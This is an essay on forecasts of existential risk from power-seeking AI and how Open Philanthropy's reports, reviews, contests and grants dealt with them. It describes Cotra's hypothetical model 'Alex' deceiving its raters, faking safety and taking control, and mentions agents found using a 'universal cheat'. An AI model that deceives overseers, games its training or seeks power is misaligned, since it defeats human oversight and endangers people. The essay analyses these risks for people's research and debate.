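Carlsmith had discussed this problem in his report and included a version with only three premises: the systems are possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these also gives about 5%. But he had already settled on his six numbers and tried to keep the two versions consistent, so he didn't think the exercise did much to remove the bias. Soares got 77% with three premises, eight points more than with six, and took the difference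 as a sign that the extra steps had lowered even his own estimate.

Carlsmith's main defence was that some claims require several separate things to happen. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that not splitting such a claim into parts can hide how much it requires. His example for Soares was predicting that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Some of the AI premises also seemed largely separate to him, such as when AI arrives and how hard it is to control. But he agreed that a fast takeoff or general incompetence could make several premises true together, and said he was thinking of revising the fifth for that reason.

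He had already raised the probability of the fourth premise because of what the second and third imply, so he did not commit the fallacy in its simplest form. Whether he raised the probabilities of the later premises enough depends on what the world would be like if the earlier ones were true, which we can't learn from the arithmetic.

Critics also objected to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to divide into steps. Rob Bensinger, commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which he thought was far too high. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, but that version gives the same result because humanity is safe if any one of the premises fails.

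Soares suggested an argument in which humanity survives only if three things go right: it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take the problem seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that people might survive without all three. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains a similar complaint, that Carlsmith asked how people might avoid catastrophe instead of how they might reach a state in which it was extremely unlikely.

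### What Soares expected to go wrong

Soares also expected AI developers to behave less sensibly than Carlsmith did. He thought the third premise would be true if learning to control AI took longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first careless deployment, even if it wasn't extraordinarily difficult. He imagined a company that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans no longer appear, and carries on.

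Carlsmith thought a company that saw such plans would react much more strongly. He also expected researchers to spend years working with early versions of these systems, learning from their failures and from limited deployments before trusting them with more.

On the fifth premise, Soares doubted that there would be a trillion-dollar disaster to learn from. He thought very few systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, because a small improvement in a system's thinking can greatly change what it achieves. For example, an almost finished design for a deadly microscopic machine does far less harm than a finished one. Carlsmith replied that technologies often improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic came later.

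Even if a warning came, Soares expected governments to waste it. He argued that Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet he did not expect governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly convincing but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He could imagine research bans, and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters, if an AI system killed 50 million people before it was stopped. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but thought an AI was very unlikely to do that much harm and no more.

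### Whether AI would want that much power

The philosopher David Thorstad thought the risk was much lower than Carlsmith did. According to *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he had put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He later considered even that too high, and doubted that anyone could estimate such a risk sensibly. Carlsmith replied that anyone who puts the risk at 0.00002% must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 0.2%.

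Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gave a fuller argument, directed mainly at the third and fourth premises. He separated three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't establish the second, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad would benefit from more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim is much stronger still. Very few of the many people who want more money want to rule the world. Thorstad also examined mathematical theorems meant to show that AI systems will tend to seek power, and concluded that the theorems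 don't establish the third claim either.

Thorstad thinks the argument must show more than that AI systems have flawed objectives, since the flaws could be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument must show that systems would care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or would care about something else so much that it outweighs everything.

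This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe directly from misalignment. It is weaker against Carlsmith's overall estimate, because he gave the third premise only a 40% chance and did not assume that every flawed system would try to take over. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that his report did not examine in detail the trade-offs a misaligned AI would face when deciding whether to seek power. An AI that expected to fail, or that could get most of what it wanted by cooperating, might have little reason to seek power.

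### Cotra's takeover scenario

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, reached a more alarming conclusion than Carlsmith's by asking a narrower question. She argued that AI would more likely than not take over if three assumptions were all true:

- Companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity.
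- The simplest training method she could see working continues to produce more capable models until they can advance science on their own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of work and rewards it according to human ratings and other measures of success. Alex becomes good at planning and comes to understand that it is an AI in training. Because human raters make mistakes, deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than being honest. Alex therefore learns to always look safe while deceiving people when that earns more reward.

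Magma then deploys many copies of Alex to do research. The copies change the world so quickly that people can no longer follow what they are doing. Taking control is then the best way for Alex to secure future rewards, or to pursue almost any other goal. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, Alex may just learn to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra made the first and third assumptions to show what would happen without special precautions, not because she believed them, so her conclusion is compatible with a much lower overall estimate of the risk. For example, if the chance of takeover is 60% when all three assumptions are true, and there is a 15% chance that they are, this scenario adds 9 percentage points to the total risk.

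But it does limit how low someone's estimate can be. Anyone who accepts that takeover is more likely than not under those assumptions, but puts the total risk below 10%, must think there is less than a 20% chance that all three will be true. For a total below 5%, that chance must be less than 10%. Cotra was fairly pessimistic about the first assumption, because she expected someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead and put pressure on everyone else. A low estimate therefore has to depend largely on expecting better safety work, or expecting this training method to fall short.

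### What recent evidence changes

By late 2026 the first two premises looked much more likely than Carlsmith estimated. Chan and colleagues' figures for AI's share of the research at Anthropic show that developers want AI that can carry out long projects on its own, though they don't prove that any system meets all three parts of Carlsmith's definition. If the first premise is certain and the others stay the same, his overall risk estimate rises from 5% to 8%. If the second is certain too, it reaches 10%.

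Earlier arrival also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the third premise, which was that researchers might have until 2070 to learn how to control these systems. Soares, too, told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

Evidence about how models behave is more mixed. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it said no and explained why that would be wrong. Older examples of flawed objectives mostly came from much simpler systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. Thorstad argued that models trained on most of human knowledge are less likely to make such mistakes.

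His example is some evidence against the third premise, since developers no longer have to write out every human value by hand. But although the model understands what people want, it might not act accordingly when it has a difficult task and a chance to cheat. In Cotra's scenario, Alex would give the same reassuring answer because it has learned to look safe.

Good behaviour by AI systems is still some evidence that the risk is lower. Carlsmith criticised people who let observations worry them but accept only theoretical arguments as reassurance. If finding bad behaviour should raise an estimate of the risk, then not finding it in a test that could have revealed it should lower the estimate.

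Some of the evidence from AI agents is less reassuring than Thorstad's conversation. METR and Redwood Research investigated agents' behavior in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and found that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". This supports the third premise somewhat, because it suggests training had not given the agents exactly the objectives their developers wanted. Cheating is still very different from seeking power over people. The discovery also gives developers a chance to respond, and Carlsmith expected such warnings to make the fourth premise less likely.

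No known incident has come close to causing the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise, so there is still no direct evidence about the fifth, which concerns whether people could regain control after a disaster of that size. Carlsmith and Soares also differed most, in relative terms, on the fifth premise.

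## How the reports were reviewed, published and challenged

Soares wrote his comments as one of 12 reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Most reviewers gave their own probabilities as well as their objections. The reviews are public, although two reviewers stayed anonymous. Their estimates of the overall risk by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), with a median of just under 3%. Readers could see from the reviews how far informed people disagreed and over which premises.

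### From draft to publication

Researchers read widely and interviewed experts, then circulated drafts and revised them after collecting comments. In the acknowledgements of *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) credits Karnofsky with prompting the work and Cotra with guiding it throughout. Six people reviewed drafts in depth, including Roodman, whose model Davidson was assessing. Another person checked the code. Davidson also thanks Alexander Berger and others who worked on the funder's near-term causes, which competed with AI for money.

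Someone who had observed the team recalled, in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that its investigations took more than a year and that expert review was a slow final step before publication. An engineer who worked on Davidson's takeoff report said that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson spent the following year adding features, responding to feedback and checking how robust the results were. The report came out in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

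The engineer said the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT appeared, which counts against reading the timing as a sign that Open Philanthropy held back a forecast of short timelines until ChatGPT had made such forecasts respectable. The commenter added that a slow organisation could hardly have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy and polished a long report within two months. Still, for about 13 months the funder had an argument for faster AI progress that most outsiders could not examine.

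Cotra released her report on biological anchors much earlier in the process, as a draft in shared files, and never finalised it. Readers could criticise it sooner, but other researchers also began to rely on it. When Davidson published his growth report in June 2021, he still called Cotra's report a draft but based much of his probability of advanced AI on her framework.

### Showing what a conclusion rests on

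Open Philanthropy expected its researchers to show what a report's conclusions were based on and how confident they were in each part, a norm it called "reasoning transparency". Muehlhauser explained the norm in a guide that Open Philanthropy published in December 2017. He advised authors to open with a summary linked to the supporting sections, to identify the most important considerations, and to say how confident they were in each major claim and what support they had for it.

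Muehlhauser wanted readers to know whether a claim came from a careful study of the research, a quick skim or a vague impression. He thought scientific papers often did this badly. They may give little indication of how certain each claim is, or cite a whole book without a page number. In his own report on insomnia, for example, he repeated a claim about a device for measuring sleep but added "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". In a report on consciousness, he told readers which assumptions he had held before he started, so that they would not mistake them for findings.

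His most thorough example was GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which had 125 endnotes, but he considered that much documentation too much work for most analysts. Open Philanthropy had also stopped trying to explain nearly all its decisions in public. *Update How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* argued that explaining nearly every decision was an appropriate goal for GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but not for a funder trying to give as effectively as it can.

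Davidson's post on explosive growth shows the norm in practice. He states his lower bound of 10% and immediately gives the two probabilities behind it. He also gives at least a 25% chance that growth will slow so much by 2100 that the economy takes about 50 years to double. He warns that the early data can't rule out roughly constant growth from 5,000 BCE to 1500 CE, and that most papers on long-run growth favour a one-off change around the industrial revolution, which would weaken his case.

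These statements help readers find the weak points but don't correct them. Cotra admitted that she had done little research on algorithmic progress, for example, and her estimate of it was badly wrong.

### Who reviewed each report

| Report | Who advised on it or examined it | What is public | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, economic history | Davidson, in his growth report | Davidson's assessment | Post and technical paper, 2020 |
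| Carlsmith, brain computation | More than 30 experts advised him | Their views, as Carlsmith describes them | Report, 2020 |
| Cotra, biological anchors | Christiano advised her; Kokotajlo and others commented on the draft | Comments on the draft | None |
| Davidson, semi-informative priors | Halpern; Hájek and Strasser; Hanson | Reviews and Davidson's replies | Report, March 2021 |
| Davidson, explosive growth | Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl, Aschenbrenner, Korinek, Growiec, Trammell and Garfinkel | Reviews | Report, June 2021 |
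| Carlsmith, power-seeking AI | 12 reviewers, including Soares, Thorstad and Kokotajlo | Reviews and most reviewers' probabilities | Report, after a public draft in 2021 |
| Davidson, takeoff speeds | Davidson gathered feedback for about a year; critics later tested the model | Critics' analyses | Report, 2023 |

At an academic journal, an editor chooses the referees, usually keeps their names and reports confidential, and can reject the paper. Open Philanthropy sought out its own reviewers and often published their names and criticisms, but none of them could block a report. For example, Benjamin Jones thought 30% growth very unlikely, but Davidson still published his own more optimistic estimate. A journal editor might have demanded changes, but might also have kept Jones's objections from readers.

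Reviewers could still improve a report, as when Davidson rounded an estimate that Hájek and Strasser had found too precise. But the funder selected the reviewers, so their views were not a representative sample of expert opinion. Some people also reviewed more than one report, including Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, who reviewed both Davidson's work on growth and Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI.

### What superforecasters thought of Carlsmith's premises

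Open Philanthropy also paid for estimates from people known for accurate forecasting rather than for work on AI. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, asked them to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each of his six premises. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

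The superforecasters first answered alone, using nearly the same survey as Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. They then discussed their answers on a shared platform, where more superforecasters joined them. In May 2023, they could revise their forecasts. Carlsmith (2023) reported the medians of their final answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
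|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall, as stated** | **5%** | **1%** |

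The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would have strong reasons to build systems that were hard to make safe. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% for them and 21% for him. But they were far more confident that catastrophe would not follow. Their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith.

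The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall risk they stated. The gap is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that splitting an argument into steps pushes the total down, but it doesn't prove it, because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the overall answers. Good Judgment had added a survey question asking forecasters whether their direct estimate differed from the product of their six probabilities.

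Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He also considered the sixth premise largely a question of ethics. But he accepted that if higher estimates would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried. He had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was, so he had less reason to change his mind.

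The superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model came from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which was also meant to test whether argument would bring people's estimates closer together. From June to October, superforecasters and specialists discussed threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to Carlsmith, some specialists still disagreed significantly with the superforecasters about the risk of various kinds of extinction.

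One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, doubted that most superforecasters had engaged with the arguments in any depth, and said there was hardly any debate in the participant's own group. If other groups were similar, the lasting disagreement is weak evidence of how convincing the arguments were.

Superforecasters' answers also differed widely between the two exercises. In the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. In the Good Judgment project, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by the same year and, if AGI arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The gap may partly reflect the different questions, since people can expect AGI without expecting it to transform society, and the release of ChatGPT between the two exercises. Even so, a tenfold difference is a reason not to treat either figure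 as superforecasters' settled view.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited anyone to challenge its views in an essay contest. The contest replaced a larger one that the Future Fund had planned before FTX collapsed, as *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022) had promised. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* had offered money for moving the fund's probability of AGI by 2043 below 3% or above 75%. The fund had also arranged for superforecasters to look for deserving entries that its judges had missed.

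Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on one of two questions:

- What is the probability that someone will develop AGI by 1 January 2043?
- If AGI arrives by 2070, what is the probability that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff judged the essays. Before reading them, the panellists put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, and the probability of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, at about 5% to 50%. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts. Open Philanthropy had considered using outside judges, but decided they could not easily tell which essays would change its staff's thinking.

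The panel received 135 submissions and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000, as Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates show that markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun efforts to control it |
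| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is less than 1% likely, by default, to become deceptive about its goals during training |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable cases give a starting estimate for the risk of AI catastrophe and takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people probably poses no existential risk |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Taking account of uncertainty at each step makes low-risk outcomes more likely |

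Halperin, Mazlish and Chow reasoned that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or kill them. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest rates. Since rates were not high, either the market was wrong or transformative AI was not close. Daniel Eth replied in the discussion of the results that investors' lack of interest in AGI was already obvious. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that excitement about AI might make people invest more, which would lower interest rates. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest, still thought interest rates were some evidence that people with a lot of money at stake did not expect AGI soon.

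Pope argued that human abilities grew suddenly because people became able to pass large amounts of knowledge to the next generation. AI developers already train their models on accumulated knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. One critic objected that an AI able to reflect on its training and deceive people could be dangerous even if its abilities had improved fairly gradually.

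Bates combined forecasters' answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low estimates more influence than a simple average does. If one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%, the simple average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Jaime Sevilla defended this method. He thought Bates's main error was treating a person's answers about different steps as independent, when someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others.

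Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not accept every winning argument and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers could not tell which points the judges had found useful. The contest was meant to change the funder's mind, so it would have been more informative if the judges had explained which arguments changed their estimates and by how much, as Muehlhauser asked analysts to do.

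Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament. Schukraft called the report the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research.

### Did the prizes reward only reassuring arguments?

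In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky later cited the contest as evidence of bias. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, and he compared them to people who criticise Stalin by saying the country needs two Stalins. He thought the funder's timelines were already too long and its risk estimates too low, and that it rewarded people for urging it further in the same direction.

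The list of winners largely supports his description of the results. The essay by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued against short timelines, and the other five winning essays argued for a lower risk or offered reasons to be less worried. The tournament, which won the separate award, also challenged the funder from the sceptical side, so all $300,000 went to sceptical work.

This doesn't show why the judges chose those essays. If half of the good entries had argued for less concern, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that six picked at random all did. If 80% had, the chance would be about 1 in 4. The contest attracted entries on both sides. Hobbhahn's case for shorter timelines did not win, but neither did Sanders's argument for longer ones, so a reassuring conclusion was not enough to win.

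When Schukraft announced the results, he wrote that it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the judges were looking for the best challenges to their views. He added that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views very much as a group. The judges' interest in challenges explains only part of the pattern. Even the most worried panellist put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, so an essay could also have challenged the judges by arguing that the risk was higher.

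A commenter replying to Yudkowsky in 2025 doubted that the contest revealed much about how Open Philanthropy worked. The commenter argued that one could just as easily predict that a badly run funder would reward alarming forecasts to make its own views look moderate. The commenter also thought Open Philanthropy would not have held the contest if the Future Fund had not started one first, and had the impression that Open Philanthropy's staff were not excited about the entries.

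## How the reports entered grant decisions

By 2021 Open Philanthropy had several AI forecasts that used different methods and gave different dates. To act on them, its staff had to combine them into one view, decide how much money that view justified and choose grants. Karnofsky combined the forecasts in public, but the evidence about budgets and grants comes mostly from interviews and later recollections.

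### Karnofsky's combined forecast

In *AI Timelines*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports behind these estimates to inform its grants for the long-term future.

| Forecast, as Karnofsky summarised it | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
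|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| **Karnofsky's own view** | **Over 10%** | **About 50%** | **About 67%** |

Karnofsky gave no formula for combining these figures. A simple average of the three forecasts for 2100 is 57%, ten points below his own. He stayed closer to Cotra and the survey because he used Davidson's priors mainly to decide how sceptical to be at the outset. They suggested to him that transformative AI soon would not be very surprising, given AI research's short history and fast-growing investment. He also treated the forecasts as if they concerned the same milestone, which he acknowledged was a simplification.

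He considered a wide range of other views reasonable. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a discussion Yudkowsky started in December 2025, he quoted what he had written in 2021. He could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40 to 50%, or the chance by 2060 at 25 to 75%, but he had trouble understanding anyone who put the chance by 2036 below 10%.

The forecast was part of a series of posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky explained the argument using the feedback loop from Davidson's growth report. AI that could do all the work people do to advance science would restart the loop, and thousands of years of change might then happen much faster. Civilisation could then spread far beyond Earth and stay stable for a very long time.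 People alive just before the change would have the last chance to shape it, so a dollar that made a bad outcome slightly less likely could help an enormous number of people.

In 2014 he had found the argument interesting, but the big stakes were not enough to persuade him because he saw no action a funder could take with confidence. In global health, he could see both the evidence and what to do. He gave two main reasons for changing his mind. He had spent years thinking about the problem and learning what research might help, and deep learning had advanced so far that he could begin to picture the systems that might be dangerous. The grants therefore depended both on when AI might arrive and on having something useful to fund.

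### From a forecast to a budget

Open Philanthropy needed to settle its priorities because it planned to give away much more money each year. In 2018 and early 2019 it was deciding which causes would get most of the increase, Ajeya Cotra said in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. AI timelines seemed the most urgent of the factual questions that "could impact where the budget went". 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.

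She described three main worldviews. One focuses on the long-term future, one on people alive today or soon, and one counts animals too and so spends most of its money on them. Open Philanthropy could divide its money between them in several ways:

- **By stakes.** All the money goes to the worldview with the most good at stake. Cotra thought most reasonable calculations would favour the long-term one, because the future could contain so many people.
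- **By plausibility.** Each worldview gets a share that matches how likely the funder thinks it is to be right.
- **By fairness agreements.** Each worldview gets the share it would have negotiated before anyone knew the facts about the world.

Forecasts of AI matter most when money is divided between worldviews by fairness agreements, the deals the worldviews would have made in advance. Cotra imagined a world in which the greatest threat to humanity was an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone. The long-term worldview would have agreed to give up money in such a safe world in exchange for more in a dangerous one, so evidence that dangerous AI might arrive soon would increase its share. Forecasts matter less when money is divided by how much each worldview has at stake, because a change of 20 years in AI's expected arrival would rarely alter which has the most. They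 also matter less when it is divided by how plausible each worldview is, because plausibility depends largely on ethical judgments.

Cotra wanted to mix all three methods, but she was wary of relying heavily on fairness agreements because they depend on what people holding each worldview would have expected beforehand. It is hard to say, for example, whether there is more suffering on factory farms than someone should have predicted at the start of the Industrial Revolution. She gave no formula for turning a probability of AI into a share of the budget.

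Forecasts also affect how much good a grant must do to be worth making. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) said she was trying to work out how much the "last long-termist dollar" would reduce existential risk. A funder can save its money, so a grant is worthwhile only if it does more good per dollar than the least useful grant the funder would otherwise make. For instance, if the last $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a $10 million grant should reduce it by at least 0.001 points.

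Shorter timelines tend to lower this bar, because money left unspent when AI takes control can't help prevent it. A funder with $8 billion for AI risk can spend $200 million a year if it has 40 years, but $800 million a year if it has ten, and spending four times as fast means accepting weaker grants.

Open Philanthropy built an explicit model of when to spend money on its near-term causes. In his review of 2020, Karnofsky said the model covered how quickly opportunities get worse as yearly spending rises, how fast they disappear as the world improves, what other donors will give and how much investments will earn. He said it had informed a decision to allocate $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. In the same review, he described the AI reports only as relevant to future funding priorities and did not connect them to a sum of money. This fits Cotra's remark that staff working on near-term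 causes used quantitative estimates much more than those working on the long-term future. The latter, she said, spent much of their effort persuading people to work on neglected problems at all.

### Why the median may matter little

A funder might reasonably spend a large part of its budget preparing for transformative AI by 2036, even if it considers that unlikely. Suppose it divides its budget between this early scenario and later arrival. Suppose also that each doubling of spending on a scenario does as much good as the last, provided that scenario occurs, but that a doubling does five times as much good in the early scenario, perhaps because few other people are preparing for it.

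The best split is then proportional to each scenario's probability times its value. If early arrival has a 10% chance, it scores 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and later arrival scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The early scenario should get 0.5/1.4, or 36%, of the money.

| Chance of AI by 2036 | Share if money does half as much good in the early scenario | Share if it does the same | Share if it does five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
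| 10% | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 83% |

In this example, two forecasters who both give a 10% chance by 2036 should divide the money in the same way, even if their medians are 2050 and 2090. A different median matters when it also changes the early probability. A median of 2032 implies more than a 50% chance by 2036, so most of the money would go to preparing for early arrival. Cotra told Kokotajlo in the 2021 session that the difference between 2032 and 2050 "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". She added that staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines than hers.

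The result also depends heavily on how much more effective spending is if AI comes early, which a forecast of dates cannot determine. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave several reasons to think it is more effective: fewer people are working on the problem now, it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and early arrival is riskier, leaving more risk to reduce.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* takes the other side. The version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, explains that later AI would give money time to grow and researchers time to train others, so people may be able to remove more of the risk. The note also considers how good the future would be if AI doesn't take over. Late arrival might give authoritarian governments more influence over that future, while early arrival might make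 an extreme concentration of power more likely. The note is explicitly rough, but it shows that funders can't just assume a multiplier of five.

### Choosing grants for short and long timelines

Forethought's note suggests that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Some of that work is still useful if AI takes longer, because it builds a research community that can turn to other problems. But some projects that take many years to produce results have to start early, so a funder can't safely postpone all of them until it knows timelines are long.

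Training new researchers is slow, but it can still produce results fairly soon. Cotra said in 2021 that grantmakers liked to fund senior people who could mentor several junior ones, because the field could then grow exponentially. Coefficient Giving cites MATS, a training programme that was a side project when it received its first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. That growth took about seven years, so the grant would be useful even if transformative AI arrived well before Cotra's median.

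People who expect AI soon can also disagree about what to fund. Karnofsky recalled in 2025 that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. He also recalled pressure to judge success by the amount of money granted. He thought following this advice would often have led to worse decisions, even if AI turned out to be very close. He was defending his own record, but his point about policy is plausible, since laws and institutions may take years to prepare.

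In 2021 Open Philanthropy did not formally divide its long-term budget between short and long timelines, so its budget categories don't show how much it spent on each.

### What people remembered in 2025

Yudkowsky believed that long AI timelines and low risk estimates had effectively determined Open Philanthropy's funding. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the funder's view, and that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the risk of ruin above 10% had controlled substantial money.

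Karnofsky replied that he had overseen the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 and had spent a lot of time asking what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He considered a 10 to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 plenty of reason to act urgently. He also indicated that the top of his range for the chance of catastrophe had been higher then than the 50% or so he would give now. By his account, then, he did not hold the low estimate of risk that Yudkowsky attributed to the funder.

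Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy funded, had the impression that most of the funder's AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, and many thought them likely. He argued that the funder's grants would have been very different if it had assumed that AI was over 30 years away and the risk was under 10%. He acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of this. His main evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 post, which tied the priority of AI to the chance that it would arrive within 20 years.

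Shah, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarised the organisation's beliefs around 2020. But he doubted that these beliefs much influenced its grants for technical research, because people almost always prefer to prepare for shorter timelines and higher risks.

Others recalled that people close to the funder had expected AI sooner than Cotra did. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the philosopher William MacAskill said that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the funder. The speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly,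 for fear of attracting people to AI who ignored the danger. If this was common, the published reports may have made the funder's circle look less worried about early AI than it was.

Yudkowsky could be right about the organisation's average belief, and Karnofsky and Shlegeris could be right about which scenarios its grants were meant for. In the example above, a funder that thinks early AI has only a 10% chance still spends over a third of its money preparing for it. A median of 2050 therefore doesn't imply that the funder ignored early AI, but shorter timelines could still have changed the budget. Cotra's 2021 statement is the best evidence that they would have, because she made it before anyone was assigning blame. Shah's claim is compatible with hers, since he was discussing the choice of technical grants and she was discussing the funder's priorities.

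The main accounts of how the reports affected grant decisions come from people with a stake in the question. Karnofsky had made the decisions, Shlegeris and Shah had worked at organisations that received grants, and Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy had treated his institute's warnings badly. The 2016 post is stronger evidence than their memories, but it only explains why AI became a priority and doesn't cover how staff chose each grant.

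When Shlegeris presented his case, Yudkowsky answered that preparing for early AI "just in case" was not enough. He thought researchers would produce harmful work if their funder told them the danger was probably distant and unlikely to kill everyone. His claim is about what the funder told researchers, so evidence about which scenarios the grants were for can't show whether he was right.

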